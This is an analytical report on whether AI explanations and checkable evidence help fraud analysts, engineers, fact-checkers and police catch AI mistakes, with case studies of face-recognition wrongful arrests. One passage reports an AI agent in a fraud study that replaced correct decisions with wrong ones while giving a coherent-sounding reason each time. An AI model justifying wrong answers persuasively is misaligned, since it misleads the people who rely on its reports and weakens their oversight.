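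Participants did much worse on cases where the model's score was far from the truth. The odds of a correct answer fell by about 80% for each step on the researchers' measure of the model's error. Over-reliance probably explains some of this, but cases that mislead a model may also be hard for people. The researchers see a risk of automation bias when confidence rises but accuracy does not. They did not report whether people who saw explanations followed wrong scores more often than people who didn't.

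The experiment also tested the measures developers use to choose between explanation methods. One is how quickly the model becomes uncertain as factors are removed in order of their supposed importance. Another is how far an explanation concentrates on a few factors, on the assumption that people find short explanations easier to use.

None of these measures predicted which explanations people would find clear or which would make them confident. The version that scored best on the removal test, with zeros for missing factors, had odds of a "clear" rating 43% below average. For the most concentrated version, the odds were 32% below average. Explanations that concentrated on fewer factors were also associated with lower confidence. No version clearly led to better decisions, so there was little opportunity to test whether the measures could predict them.

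*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) gives a related reason why a technically better explanation may not help. An explanation has to describe the model's reasoning accurately and people have to understand the model better as a result, but a technical test measures only the accuracy.

Explanations have helped people in some other tasks. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive writing with help from AI. Similar examples, highlighted words and even randomly highlighted words all reliably improved their decisions. The random highlights contained no information about the model's reasons, so an improvement doesn't prove that people understood an explanation. Both the task and the results differ from those of the fraud analysts, who already knew what suspicious payments look like.

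### Explanations made for rankings

In the fraud experiments, each explanation covered a single case. For an analyst with a ranked list, it might be more useful to explain why one case ranks above another. Varasteh, Bogina and colleagues (2026), in *Why This, Not That?*, note that most research on recommendation software also focuses on explanations of single items, and they propose explaining why one item ranks above another as a new task.

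Pliatsika and colleagues explain why one item ranks above another by swapping the two items' values factor by factor and seeing how the rank changes. Their example is a ranking of computer science departments by publications in four research areas. Stanford scores higher than Georgia Tech in three of the four, but Georgia Tech ranks one place higher because of its strength in the fourth, computer systems. A list of Stanford's strengths would not have shown why it ranked lower.

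They then tested whether explanations of a department's rank work better than explanations of its score. Seven people saw explanations of ranks and six saw explanations of scores, and each answered 22 questions about the departments. The rank group got 73% right and the score group 67%, a difference well within the margin of error for so few people. Nobody answered the questions without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either kind helped.

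*RankSHAP* (Chowdhury, Zick and Allan, 2024) explains a whole list at once. The method uses Shapley values to divide a standard measure of how well search results are ordered among the words in the texts. Thirty participants each saw ten sets of five short passages, with a chart of the most important words. They tried to reproduce the software's ordering of the passages and guess the search query.

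The researchers scored participants' orderings by the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. RankSHAP scored 0.56, the next best method 0.52, and random charts 0.23. Five passages form ten pairs, so participants got about 7.8 pairs right with RankSHAP, 7.6 with the next best method, and 6.2 with random charts. The queries participants guessed had a similarity to the real query of 0.69 with RankSHAP and 0.58 with the next best method. The paper's text reports gains of 19% and 31% over the other methods, but the scores above give gains of only 8% and 19%.

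Real explanations of a ranking therefore seem to help people work out what the software did, which is useful for checking the reasons for a rank. But investigators also need to know whether the top candidate is the right one, and neither experiment tested whether explanations help with that. A person could understand why the software ranked a candidate first and still not realize that it was the wrong one.

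### Speed, audit and appeal

Organisations may have other reasons to show factors, even if doing so doesn't improve analysts' decisions. The factors could save time, help auditors find faults in a model, or give customers something to dispute.

Google Cloud tells banks that showing factors can shorten investigations, but cites no test. In the 2021 fraud experiment, analysts were faster with explanations than with the payment details alone, but the score alone saved them about as much time. In 2024, two of the three explanation methods slowed analysts down. In the 2026 experiment, no version reliably made people faster, and the one that used zeros for missing factors made a typical decision take 16% longer.

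The slowdown in 2024 came partly from an assumption by Amarasinghe and colleagues, who added ten minutes for every transaction that an analyst passed to a senior colleague. The analysts passed transactions on slightly more often with SHAP than with the score alone, which accounts for about six of the 16 extra seconds. SHAP was also the first explanation they saw, so they might have become faster with practice.

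Money-laundering cases could be different, because an analyst may have months of account activity to search. Pointing the analyst to the right payments could save more time than the explanation takes to read. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system for finding money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move money. SHAP picks the ten largest of 280 factors, and a language model turns them into a short text for the analyst. The share of useful alerts rose from 61% to 89%, and the number of alerts rose from 211 to 302 a month.

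However, the system introduced the explanations along with a new detection model that replaced an older set of rules, so better detection alone could have produced these results. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* calls the written explanations critical to getting analysts to use the system. That is a practical benefit, but it doesn't show that analysts investigate faster or better.

Fluent text can also make a wrong decision look reasonable. Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, had an AI agent investigate uncertain cases from simulated payment data. The agent was right 65.0% of the time, compared with 71.7% for a simple cut-off on the fraud model's scores. When the agent disagreed with the model, it usually replaced a correct decision with a wrong one, and gave a coherent reason each time.

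Factors are more useful for audits, because an auditor can compare thousands of cases and rerun the model. Pliatsika and colleagues examined software that ranked 2,000 applicants for jobs at a moving company. In one model, race raised some applicants by roughly 400 places. In another, sex and race often mattered more than the ability to lift weights, and they still influenced the ranking after an attempt to remove the bias. Someone reviewing one applicant at a time would probably not have noticed either pattern.

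Banks can also use factors to deal with repeat alerts. A customer who scored highly in March may score highly again in April for the same behaviour. Google Cloud suggests comparing the two months' factors to see whether anything has changed enough to justify a new investigation.

*AGOP-IxG* (2026) warns that plausible but inaccurate explanations can do harm when people use them to audit fairness, contest decisions or meet disclosure rules. For these purposes, the figures have to describe the model correctly, and in the paper's tests no method was best in every situation. The technical measures that failed to predict what analysts would find clear are useful here. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues recommend keeping them for finding faults in models and explanations.

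An explanation can be less precise if the customer only wants to correct a fact in an appeal. A customer who learns that a "new address" raised their score can show that they have lived there for years, even if 0.25 is the wrong figure for the address's contribution. Advice on how to get a different result is harder to give. In the ranking of computer science departments, interdisciplinary research contributed most to Texas A&M's score, but computer systems research contributed most to its rank. A department that relied on the explanation of its score could work on the wrong area and fail to improve its rank.

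## Giving investigators evidence they can check for themselves

The factor lists shown to fraud analysts describe how a model arrived at a score. Software can instead show investigators direct evidence about the answer, such as a document, a log entry or a code change that an engineer can undo. This should help most when checking an answer takes much less work than finding one.

### Why a drawn path helps and a list of factors often doesn't

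*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer. In its main example, an AI says that there is a way through a maze, and a person has to decide whether that is true. Without an explanation, the person must either trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI also draws its path, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall.

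Highlighted text can also give people evidence they can check, but only for some questions. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source that says Einstein was born in Ulm is enough to confirm his birthplace. But an AI that wrongly calls a film review positive can highlight the praise in the opening lines, which will look convincing to anyone who doesn't read the damning conclusion.

The saving in time can be put as a formula. Let s be the time a person needs to do the task alone, v the time needed to check the AI's answer, and a the chance that the answer is right. A person who checks first, and does the task alone only if the answer fails, spends on average

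v + (1 − a) × s

Checking an AI's answer saves time on average only if v is less than a × s, where v is the time the check takes, a is the probability that the AI is right, and s is the time the task takes without the AI. For a task that takes an hour and an AI that is right 40% of the time, the check has to take less than 24 minutes. The formula assumes that the check never misleads and that a wrong answer is no help at all.

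Even a poor AI can raise accuracy if people can check its answers reliably. Fok and Weld imagine someone who classifies 80% of images correctly, working with an AI that gets 10% right. If this person always recognises when the AI is right and otherwise does the task alone, they will be right 82% of the time (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80).

Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the AI's explanation let people verify its answer. In all five where it did, people working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, including the 2021 fraud experiment, they did not outperform both. In the remaining three they did, but so did people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

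This pattern fits the argument, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and they did so after the results were published. The five successes came from mazes, trivia and other questions with definite answers, so the pattern may reflect the tasks as much as the explanations. Fok and Weld believe that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation.

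They give two reasons why people rarely catch an AI's mistakes from a list of factors. The AI may give a sensible-sounding reason for a wrong answer, or it may give a bad reason for a correct answer, so people reject the answer. Even someone who spots a wrong answer has to do the whole task, so the explanation saves no time.

A ranked list is also harder to check because the investigator has to choose among candidates. Fok and Weld describe a maze with three exits, where the task is to find the exit with the shortest route from the start. They predict that drawing only the route to the recommended exit would not help much, but that drawing the shortest routes to all three would. They did not test this, but if they are right, evidence for the top candidate is of limited use to an investigator without evidence for the candidates below it.

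Microsoft's *Verification-focused explanations* recommends the idea to software designers as a way to reduce over-reliance. It also warns that such measures can backfire and tells designers to test them with the people who will use the system.

### Evidence beside an AI's verdict

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested how people use evidence and written explanations when an AI checks facts. The study recruited 208 people online, who each judged eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, a language model gave a verdict of true or false and its certainty as a percentage. On the same screen, participants could click to open two documents on which the model had based its verdict.

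All three groups saw the AI's verdict and the percentage. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of why the model was more or less certain, and the third read no explanation. Participants had up to five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. The researchers had picked the claims so that half the verdicts were wrong.

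| Group | Used the verdict when it was right | Used the verdict when it was wrong | Opened both documents for every claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Explanation of the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| All participants | 73.4% | 35.7% | 64% |

Participants could tell right verdicts from wrong ones to some extent, but about a third of the verdicts they accepted were wrong. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they used the AI's verdict. The explanations did affect how much people read, since far more people opened every document when they had no explanation.

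The percentages also swayed people. They used 62.6% of the model's high-certainty verdicts and 46.5% of its low-certainty ones, although the researchers had balanced the claims so that high-certainty verdicts were right no more often.

This experiment doesn't directly test Fok and Weld's argument, because every group had the documents. A group without them would have shown whether evidence helps people reject wrong verdicts. The comparison of right and wrong verdicts also uses only four claims of each kind, and the wrong verdicts may have been unusually easy or hard to spot. People who choose to do more research don't necessarily find the right answer.

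The clearest result is that people read evidence when it is easy to reach. Only three of the 208 people never opened a document. In earlier experiments that Warren and colleagues cite, people had to follow links to other websites to see the evidence, and they did so 10% to 28% of the time.

Evidence can even make the AI unnecessary. In a small trial before the main experiment, Warren and colleagues asked participants whether each claim was true, with no time limit. Participants often concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question and added the time limit to make people pay more attention to the AI. In the formula above, two short documents make s so small that an AI's verdict can save hardly any time.

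Participants who trusted the AI more used its verdicts more often (a correlation of 0.43) and said less often that they had relied on the documents (−0.29). The paper also reports negative correlations between trust and use of the verdicts within each of the three groups. Trust and use of the verdicts differed little between the groups, so these correlations are hard to reconcile with the positive overall one, and one set of numbers is probably wrong. The link between trust and relying less on the documents doesn't show which caused the other. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

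The researchers removed the names of the documents' sources and told participants to treat all of them as reasonably reliable. Some participants tried to judge reliability anyway, and took statistics as a sign that a document was reliable. An investigator would have to find out where a document came from as well as read it.

### Five suspects from thousands of code changes

Engineers who trace outages often have evidence they can check quickly. In 2024, Meta described a tool for tracing outages in its web services. Many teams constantly add changes to the shared repository that holds the code for these services, so when something breaks, any of thousands of recent changes could be the cause. The tool gives the engineer a list of five candidates.

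Simple rules first cut the thousands of changes to a few hundred, using facts such as which team owns a piece of code and which code the broken system runs. A language model then ranks the remaining changes, but it can't process several hundred at once. The tool therefore gives the model at most 20 changes at a time and has it pick the five most likely causes. The tool pools these picks and repeats the process until only five changes remain.

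If 300 changes got past the rules and each group sent five forward, the rounds would go like this:

| Round | Changes at the start | Groups | Changes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 15 | 75 |
| 2 | 75 | 4 | 20 |
| 3 | 20 | 1 | 5 |

The right change reaches the final list only if every round keeps it. If the rules never removed it and each of the three rounds kept it 75% of the time, it would reach that list in 42% of investigations (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). A candidate's similarity score in a face search doesn't depend on who else is in the gallery, but a change can drop out of these rounds because it happened to share a group with five others that looked more suspicious. The engineer sees only the five changes left at the end.

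Meta tested the tool on past investigations, using only the information available when each one began, and reported that the true cause was among the five suggestions in 42% of them. Five changes picked at random from 300 would include the cause less than 2% of the time, so the tool narrows the search a great deal. But in the other 58% of investigations, all five suggestions were wrong. Meta did not say how often the true cause was ranked first.

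The tool also had little information to work with, because engineers may know only an investigation's title and what seems to be broken when it opens. Meta said the biggest improvement came from training the model, a small version of Llama 2, on about 5,000 examples built from old investigations with known causes.

Such a list saves time only if an engineer can check each change quickly. Suppose finding the cause without the tool takes two hours, and the engineer checks all five suggestions before starting a search from scratch. If the list includes the cause 42% of the time, it saves time on average only when each check takes less than about ten minutes.

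Meta acknowledged that the tool could suggest wrong causes and mislead engineers, and described two safeguards. Engineers can check the tool's results by reproducing them independently. The tool also measures its confidence and withholds answers that score too low, so it helps in fewer investigations but its answers should be right more often. Meta gave no figures for either safeguard and did not say whether the 42% was measured with the confidence cut-off in place.

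The protection from the first safeguard depends on what the engineer reproduces. Finding in the logs that the errors began in the code that a change had altered would be evidence about the cause, whereas rerunning the ranking and getting the same five changes would show only that the tool is consistent.

### Ranked causes with links to the data

Meta also has an older, broader system, DrP, in which engineers write their usual investigation steps as programs that run when an alarm goes off. Somani, Talwar and colleagues (2025) report in *DrP* that over 300 teams use it for about 50,000 automatic analyses a day. The system includes models that rank thousands of changes to code and settings, using the wording of each change and how close it came to the alarm, and mark them as high or medium confidence. The results can include the evidence behind them.

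According to Somani and colleagues, DrP cut the average time to resolve an incident by 20%, and by more than 80% for some teams. Meta summarised this in December 2025 as a reduction of "20-80%", which makes the average sound larger than it was. The figures cover the whole system, so they don't show how much the ranking contributed.

*Teaching AI to Fight Fires* (Mitra, 2026) describes a newer tool that investigates faults in the systems that choose what Facebook and Instagram users see. The tool queries several data sources at once and gives the engineer a ranked list of possible causes, with links to the supporting data. In one example, errors in a service rose sharply. The tool ranked a settings change first, with "85% confidence", because someone had made the change at 01:17 and the errors had begun to climb at 01:22. It also reported that no new code had been deployed and that the machines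 were healthy. It proposed restoring the old settings, and the engineer agreed.

The first version of this tool gave confident recommendations on incomplete evidence, and engineers learned to ignore it. Meta then added a rule that the tool must leave out any conclusion it can't link to a specific query and its result. Mitra says this one change transformed adoption, because engineers need to check the reasoning quickly more than they need the tool to be right every time. This matches Fok and Weld's argument, but Mitra gives no figures for use before and after the rule.

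The engineer can use the linked data to confirm the two times in the example, but a fault that follows a change by five minutes may still have another cause. Mitra does not report how often causes marked "85%" are right.

Across more than 1,000 incidents, the tool's first suggestion was right about 40% of the time. When the tool and a senior engineer investigated the same incident separately, their top suggestions agreed about 80% of the time. That agreement doesn't measure how often the tool is right. If both figures describe the same incidents, the engineers' top suggestions were right at most 60% of the time, which is the 40% where the tool was right plus the 20% where the two disagreed. The figures may instead come from different incidents or different stages of an investigation.

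The 40% is not comparable with the 42% from 2024 either. The older figure includes every case where the cause was among five code changes, while the newer one is based on only the first suggestion and also covers other kinds of cause.

Mitra reports that the median time from detecting a fault to bringing it under control fell from about 9.5 hours to 3.8. This compares two periods, so other improvements at Meta may have contributed. The measure includes both the tool's time and the engineer's, and the total is what the engineers care about. Mitra points out that finding the right cause within 10 minutes saves no time if the engineer then needs another 20 to check it.

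### Undoing a change

Besides reading the evidence for a suspect change, an engineer can test it by restoring the old settings. If the errors stop, the change very probably caused them. The test works because it lets the engineer compare the same service with and without the change. The engineer doesn't need to understand why the tool ranked the change first, and the test can show that the tool was wrong.

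The result can still mislead, because the fault may have been about to clear up anyway, or restarting the service to restore the old version may have fixed an unrelated problem. To be more certain, engineers can put the change back on a test machine and see whether the fault returns.

A failed test is weaker evidence than a successful one. In December 2024, a settings change at Meta caused routing errors in every region, and restoring the old settings did not fix them because the routing was already inconsistent. @Scale's *Teaching AI to Fight Fires* (2026), an abstract of Mitra's conference talk, reports that recovery took 28 hours and more than 50 engineers. An engineer who ruled out the change because undoing it had no effect would have ruled out the real cause. Fok and Weld's maze has the same weakness, since a drawn path that crosses a wall doesn't show that the maze has no solution.

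Nobody can test a face match this way, because the theft is in the past and a detective can't rerun it without the man in the candidate photograph. Comparing his photograph with the shop's camera image again repeats the comparison that produced the match. Marking the similar features doesn't make the check much easier either, because the detective still has to judge whether they show the same person, which is the original task. In the formula, v is therefore almost as large as s.

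A detective can sometimes rule out a candidate decisively, for example with a record showing that he was in prison on the date of the theft. Confirming a candidate is harder because it takes evidence that the search did not supply and that the software therefore can't attach to the list.

### What police users ask for

Researchers have interviewed police investigators and analysts about which features they want in such tools, but the interviews didn't measure whether those features would improve their decisions.

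Nowack, Alrajeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 criminal investigators from three teams at one British agency for *Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement*. The agency did not allow recordings, so the findings rest on the interviewers' notes. The investigators wanted a summary report with each result, and one asked for "a few key elements you can go back and review". Another wanted the tool to indicate when a result was uncertain. They valued accuracy over speed, expected a person to check the output, and wanted to remain free to decide without the tool.

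Some of these requests would make checking easier, particularly the one for elements to go back to. Others were about trust. The investigators said that reasons and a confidence score would help them trust the tool, but more trust would not necessarily help them catch its mistakes. In the fact-checking experiment, people who trusted the AI more relied less on the evidence.

*What are you thinking?* (Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes the design of a system that answers investigators' questions from police data. Four British intelligence analysts looked at sample answers, and all of them wanted to understand how the system had carried out the search. They also raised concerns about information it had left out and questions it couldn't answer. Neither a list of important factors nor evidence for the results on the screen would have given them this information.

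In *Dialogue-based XAI for predictive policing*, Beer, Mindlin and colleagues gave police analysts a tool for asking questions about burglary forecasts. Every week, a police research unit in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia forecasts which residential areas face a higher risk of burglary. Analysts in local forces evaluate these forecasts and pass them on to patrols. In early 2025, four analysts from three forces tried the tool, which answered set questions about a forecast, such as which factors had mattered most and what would have changed the result.

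The analysts generally liked the tool, and two said it improved their understanding of the model. But they found many of its answers too "scientific". The factors were statistics such as the number of offences within a certain distance and period, while the analysts thought in terms of motorways, seasons and what burglars look for. One said an understandable explanation would be that the residents of an area have little money and no expensive watches, so nobody burgles them. Another wanted to know why the model had not picked a particular area, which is closer to the comparison that a ranked list requires.

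A story about watches is easy to follow, but it could also make a wrong forecast convincing because it sounds sensible. Beer and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which police officers tended to accept recommendations that matched their intuition, and explanations seldom changed their minds about those that went against it.

The analysts generally considered the explanations accurate, although they had no good way to judge. The researchers did not have access to the police model, so the tool explained a substitute trained to imitate it. The substitute used 10 of the 120 available factors. It found about a quarter to a half of the risk areas, depending on the region, and it raised many more false alarms in the regions where it found more.

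The analysts could not easily have checked the forecasts themselves, either. A forecast of high risk can be sound even if no burglary follows, and a patrol sent because of the forecast may have prevented one. The study had too few participants for quantitative measures, so it doesn't show whether the tool led to better decisions about where to send patrols.

Better evidence on British tools may take some time. The College of Policing's *Review and process evaluation of AI digital investigation tools* was due for completion in April 2026. In June the College's website still described it as a planned project, and no report appears to have come out by early December. The review aims to compare the capabilities, costs and benefits of software that sorts, links, transcribes and translates case material, and to prepare for later studies of the software's impact. Its listed aims do not include measuring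 how often officers notice a tool's mistakes. The College says that police forces' own evaluations mostly suggest gains in productivity, but that more robust evaluations are needed.

Police are adopting more of these tools. Police Professional's *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing* reports that researchers found 70 AI tools in British policing and courts, with 27 in live use and about 34 on trial. UK Parliament's *New inquiry* (2026) announces that the Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether new police technology is delivering the intended benefits.

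## How a wrong top result comes to look confirmed

To confirm a face match, police have to look for other evidence. In the United States, they often put the candidate's picture in a photo lineup and ask a witness to pick out the culprit. If the witness picks the candidate, the software's match and the witness's choice may both rest on the candidate's resemblance to the culprit, even though they seem to the detective like two separate pieces of evidence.

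### A lineup built around a lookalike

A photo lineup mixes the suspect's picture with pictures of "fillers", people the police know to be innocent. Officers choose fillers who look like the suspect so the suspect doesn't stand out. This works well if the police suspect an innocent man because of something other than his face, such as a phone record. He probably looks no more like the culprit than the fillers do, so a witness who guesses from a lineup of six will pick him about one time in six.

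A face search takes that protection away. ACLU of Florida's *Complaint* (2026) describes the problem. Lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union and its Florida branch filed it for Robert Dillon, whom police had wrongly arrested. The software has searched millions of pictures for faces like the culprit's, while the fillers only have to look like the man it found. An innocent candidate will therefore almost always look more like the culprit than the fillers do, and even a witness who remembers the culprit's face well may pick the innocent man.

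Some made-up numbers show how much this matters. Let r be the chance, before the lineup, that the suspect is the culprit. Let g be the chance that the witness picks a suspect who is guilty, and m the chance that the witness picks one who is innocent. Once the witness has picked the suspect, the chance that he is the culprit is

r × g / (r × g + (1 − r) × m)

Suppose r = 0.27, as for the top candidate in the earlier example without a threshold, and g = 0.6. If the police found the suspect through a phone record, m might be 0.1, and the witness's choice would raise the chance of guilt from 27% to 69%. If they found him through a face search, m might be 0.45, and the same choice would raise it only to 33%. A detective who treats a lineup after a face search like one after a phone record would be about twice as sure of the suspect's guilt as they should be.

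A detective can still learn something from such a lineup. A witness may have noticed the culprit's height or a scar that the camera missed, and may reject a lookalike for that reason. With the numbers above, a witness who didn't pick the candidate would lower the chance of guilt from 27% to about 21%. Dillon's lawyers therefore go a little too far when they argue that the lineup "merely repeats" the match. But a witness who picks the candidate doesn't corroborate the match, because the search supplied that face.

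The witness can also be a police officer. In 2019, police in New Jersey arrested Nijeer Parks after an officer compared him with a face search result and confirmed the match. Parks spent ten days in jail, although he had been miles from the crime and had an alibi that police could have verified. Dillon's lawyers say an officer similarly confirmed a match before Alonzo Sawyer was arrested in Maryland in 2022.

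According to the lawyers, a witness picked the wrong person from a photo lineup in more than half of the 15 wrongful arrests known by June 2026. Lineups may fail less often than that, because a collection of wrongful arrests leaves out the lineups that worked. When a witness rejects a lookalike, the police may drop him without an arrest, and the public never hears about it.

### Robert Dillon and the "93% match"

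The details of Dillon's case come mostly from his lawyers, and their claims about what the police did are allegations. Late on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. An officer viewed the surveillance footage the next morning and attached two low-resolution photographs from his phone to his report. The lawyers believe he had photographed the computer screen. The man's face in the photographs was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera.

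The lawyers believe that the police used these photographs as probes, even though Scott O'Connell, the officer in charge of the case, had the footage itself. Photographing a screen loses detail and can add glare and distort colours, so the probes were probably worse than stills taken directly from the video.

Sergeant James Walters of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the search in FACES, a system that held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. On 15 December, O'Connell wrote in his notes that the photos had "revealed a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. The figure was a similarity score, not a 93% chance that Dillon was the man. Biometric Update's *Florida man’s facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest* (2025) reported the figure before the lawsuit.

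The lawyers believe Walters did not tell O'Connell how many candidates the search had returned, what the others had scored, or how poor the probe was. If so, O'Connell never had a ranked list to check, only one name and a number that made the match look almost certain.

Dillon was a crab fisherman who lived in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away. O'Connell phoned him the same afternoon. As Dillon remembers it, O'Connell said he was looking at Dillon's mugshot and the footage and was "convinced it was you". Dillon denied it and said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had only passed the exit on the highway. He also mentioned a scar from his hairline to his nose.

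In January 2024, another officer showed the restaurant's manager six photographs, first one at a time and then all together. The manager picked Dillon and wrote that she was 100% sure. Seeing all six at once allowed her to choose whoever looked most like the culprit, and a lookalike found by software will tend to be the closest match. The police never showed the girl any photographs.

The manager only had to recognise the man's face, and she had told O'Connell that he was a regular customer whom she had seen several times. It therefore matters less than it may seem that, as Dillon's lawyers stress, she had been busy and had not witnessed the crime itself. But if she was right that the man was a regular, her account was also evidence against her choice, because he was very unlikely to live more than 300 miles away, as Dillon did.

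O'Connell also asked for records from automatic licence plate readers. The readers had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after. This is weak evidence on its own, since Dillon could have travelled in another car or on roads without readers.

After a gap of six months, O'Connell applied for an arrest warrant on 31 July 2024, and a judge signed it the next day. The lawyers allege that he left out most of what counted against the match:

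| What O'Connell knew | Did it point to Dillon? | Was it in the warrant request? |
|---|---|---|
| The search had given a "93% match" | Yes | Yes |
| The manager had picked Dillon from the lineup | Yes | Yes |
| The manager knew the culprit as a regular customer | No | No |
| Dillon lived more than 300 miles away | No | No |
| Plate readers had not recorded his vehicles in the county | No | No |
| Dillon had denied it and described his scar | No | No |

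Both items of evidence that pointed to Dillon depended on the search, unlike the four that pointed away from him. The request also stated that the manager had chosen "the same subject identified by Sergeant Walters", which would have suggested to the judge that there were two separate identifications. It did not mention the quality of the probe.

Police arrested Dillon at his home in August 2024 and held him overnight. He had to borrow money and pledge the title to his truck to get out on bond, and the prosecution went on for months before the charges were dropped.

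Some of the checks that the lawyers say O'Connell never made could have led to the real culprit without relying on the face search. The man had apparently ordered online or through an app, so McDonald's may have had his payment details or phone number. If he was a regular customer, older footage might also have shown his face more clearly.

The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs FACES, denied responsibility in its answer to the lawsuit. Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest* quotes it as saying that results "are never 'matches'" and that police must investigate independently. The office said the Jacksonville Beach officer was wrong to find probable cause, the reasonable grounds American police need for an arrest, and that any liability was his alone. It called the case "a people problem" and cited an agreement requiring the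 department to send officers for training before they used the system.

The sheriff's office is right that a search result can't establish probable cause, but that doesn't explain why an officer would think he had more than a search result. In his notes, O'Connell attributed the word "match" to the sergeant who ran the search. The policy at O'Connell's own department treated results as "strictly investigative leads" and required officers to make their own decision about a person's identity. According to the ACLU of Florida, it gave no guidance on what evidence that decision needed. An officer who had compared the photographs himself and obtained a positive identification from a lineup could have believed that he had followed the policy.

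### Four fingerprint experts and the wrong man

The FBI's misidentification of Brandon Mayfield shows that several trained examiners can check a candidate and all make the same mistake. The US Justice Department's Inspector General investigated the case in *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006).

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed 191 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent an image of it to the FBI, whose computer search returned 20 candidates. Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, was fourth on the list. An FBI examiner compared it with Mayfield's prints and concluded that the fingerprint was his. A second examiner verified the conclusion, and the head of their unit reviewed it and agreed.

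Spanish police told the FBI in April that their own comparison was negative, but the FBI stood by its identification and arrested Mayfield in May. On 19 May, when Mayfield had been in custody for two weeks, a fourth, court-appointed expert also concluded that the mark was his. The same day, Spanish police told the FBI that they had matched the mark to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud.

The four experts who wrongly accepted Mayfield's print did not make their errors independently. The second examiner and the unit head knew that a colleague had already made an identification, and the court's expert was reviewing a conclusion that the FBI had put before the court. If their errors had been independent, and each expert had a 5% chance of wrongly accepting a print as similar as Mayfield's, all four would have accepted it in only about 1 in 160,000 cases.

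All four were also comparing the same two unusually similar prints, a problem that hiding the earlier conclusions from the later experts would not have fixed. The Inspector General found that the FBI's examiners had also used circular reasoning. After studying Mayfield's clear print, they began to see its features in unclear parts of the mark, then counted those features as points of agreement.

The examiners did not know that Mayfield was a Muslim when they first identified him, so his background does not explain the original error. The Inspector General concluded that his religion, and his earlier work as a lawyer for a man convicted of terrorism offences, probably contributed to the examiners' later failure to reconsider the identification properly.

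Like Williams in the Michigan search, Mayfield looked like a convincing match even though he was not at the top of the list. Daoud's prints, which the four experts had not seen, exposed the FBI's error.

### What the courts have decided

American courts have started to rule on how much a face match can justify. In November 2026, federal judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025, after Osorio showed he was not at the bank when someone presented the cheque. He accuses Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence, Kentucky, of relying solely on face recognition to identify him, against a department policy that allowed it only for leads. Kilmer denies wrongdoing.

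ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report, quotes Meredith's opinion, in which he wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime. A face search only finds people who look like the probe, and the detective allegedly drew the conclusion about a crime from that resemblance. Meredith also saw "good reason" to think that Kilmer would not have obtained a warrant if he had fully explained how he had settled on Osorio.

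Kilmer had also argued that Osorio had not shown a violation of clearly established law. This is the test for qualified immunity, which protects American officials from paying damages unless they broke a rule that was already clear at the time. Meredith decided Kilmer was not entitled to this protection at this stage.

The ruling is narrower than the quotation may suggest. When a defendant asks a judge to dismiss a lawsuit at the start, the judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. Meredith therefore decided that an arrest like the one Osorio describes would be unlawful, but not whether Kilmer made such an arrest. Kilmer can still dispute the facts and raise immunity again once both sides have presented evidence. Other courts may find the reasoning persuasive, but a single district judge's ruling doesn't bind them.

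The word "uncorroborated" also does not specify what counts as corroboration. Detroit police ran petrol station video through face recognition software, then put a file photo of Porcha Woodruff in a lineup. A carjacking victim picked her. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that a federal judge ruled for the officer that August and found that the officer was not immediately aware of evidence that would have ruled Woodruff out as an accomplice. Woodruff's lawyer said he planned to appeal.

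The two rulings are consistent, because the Detroit officer had a witness and Kilmer, if Osorio is right, had only the match. But together they suggest that a lineup can protect an officer from liability even when a face search chose the suspect. The ACLU argued in its brief to the court, summarised in *Woodruff v. Oliver*, that the search had tainted the investigation and that the police had lacked probable cause. Dillon's lawsuit raises the same issue. If courts accept lineups of this kind as corroboration, a ban on arrests based on a match alone won't prevent many of the known errors. Detroit and Indiana have gone further and prohibit arrests based only on a match followed by a photo lineup.

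A judge who receives a warrant request can weigh only what the police disclose. NACDL's *Ohio v. Tolbert* (2026), a brief by American defence lawyers, describes a detective who asked for a search warrant. According to the brief, the detective had been warned that the face search result was only a lead, but removed every mention of the technology and wrote that police had "received an identification" from an intelligence office. The search had supplied "multiple photos of multiple people". If the brief is accurate, the judge saw a single identification and could not have known that it came from a ranked list.

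### How many cases are known

Dillon's lawyers counted 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States by June 2026. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* put the number at "over a dozen". The lawyers name 14 of these people, including Dillon. They also mention Willie Allen Lynch, whom police arrested in 2015 over a fifty-dollar drug sale. Lynch said FACES had matched him falsely, but a court denied him the documents he needed to challenge the match. It isn't clear whether he is the fifteenth.

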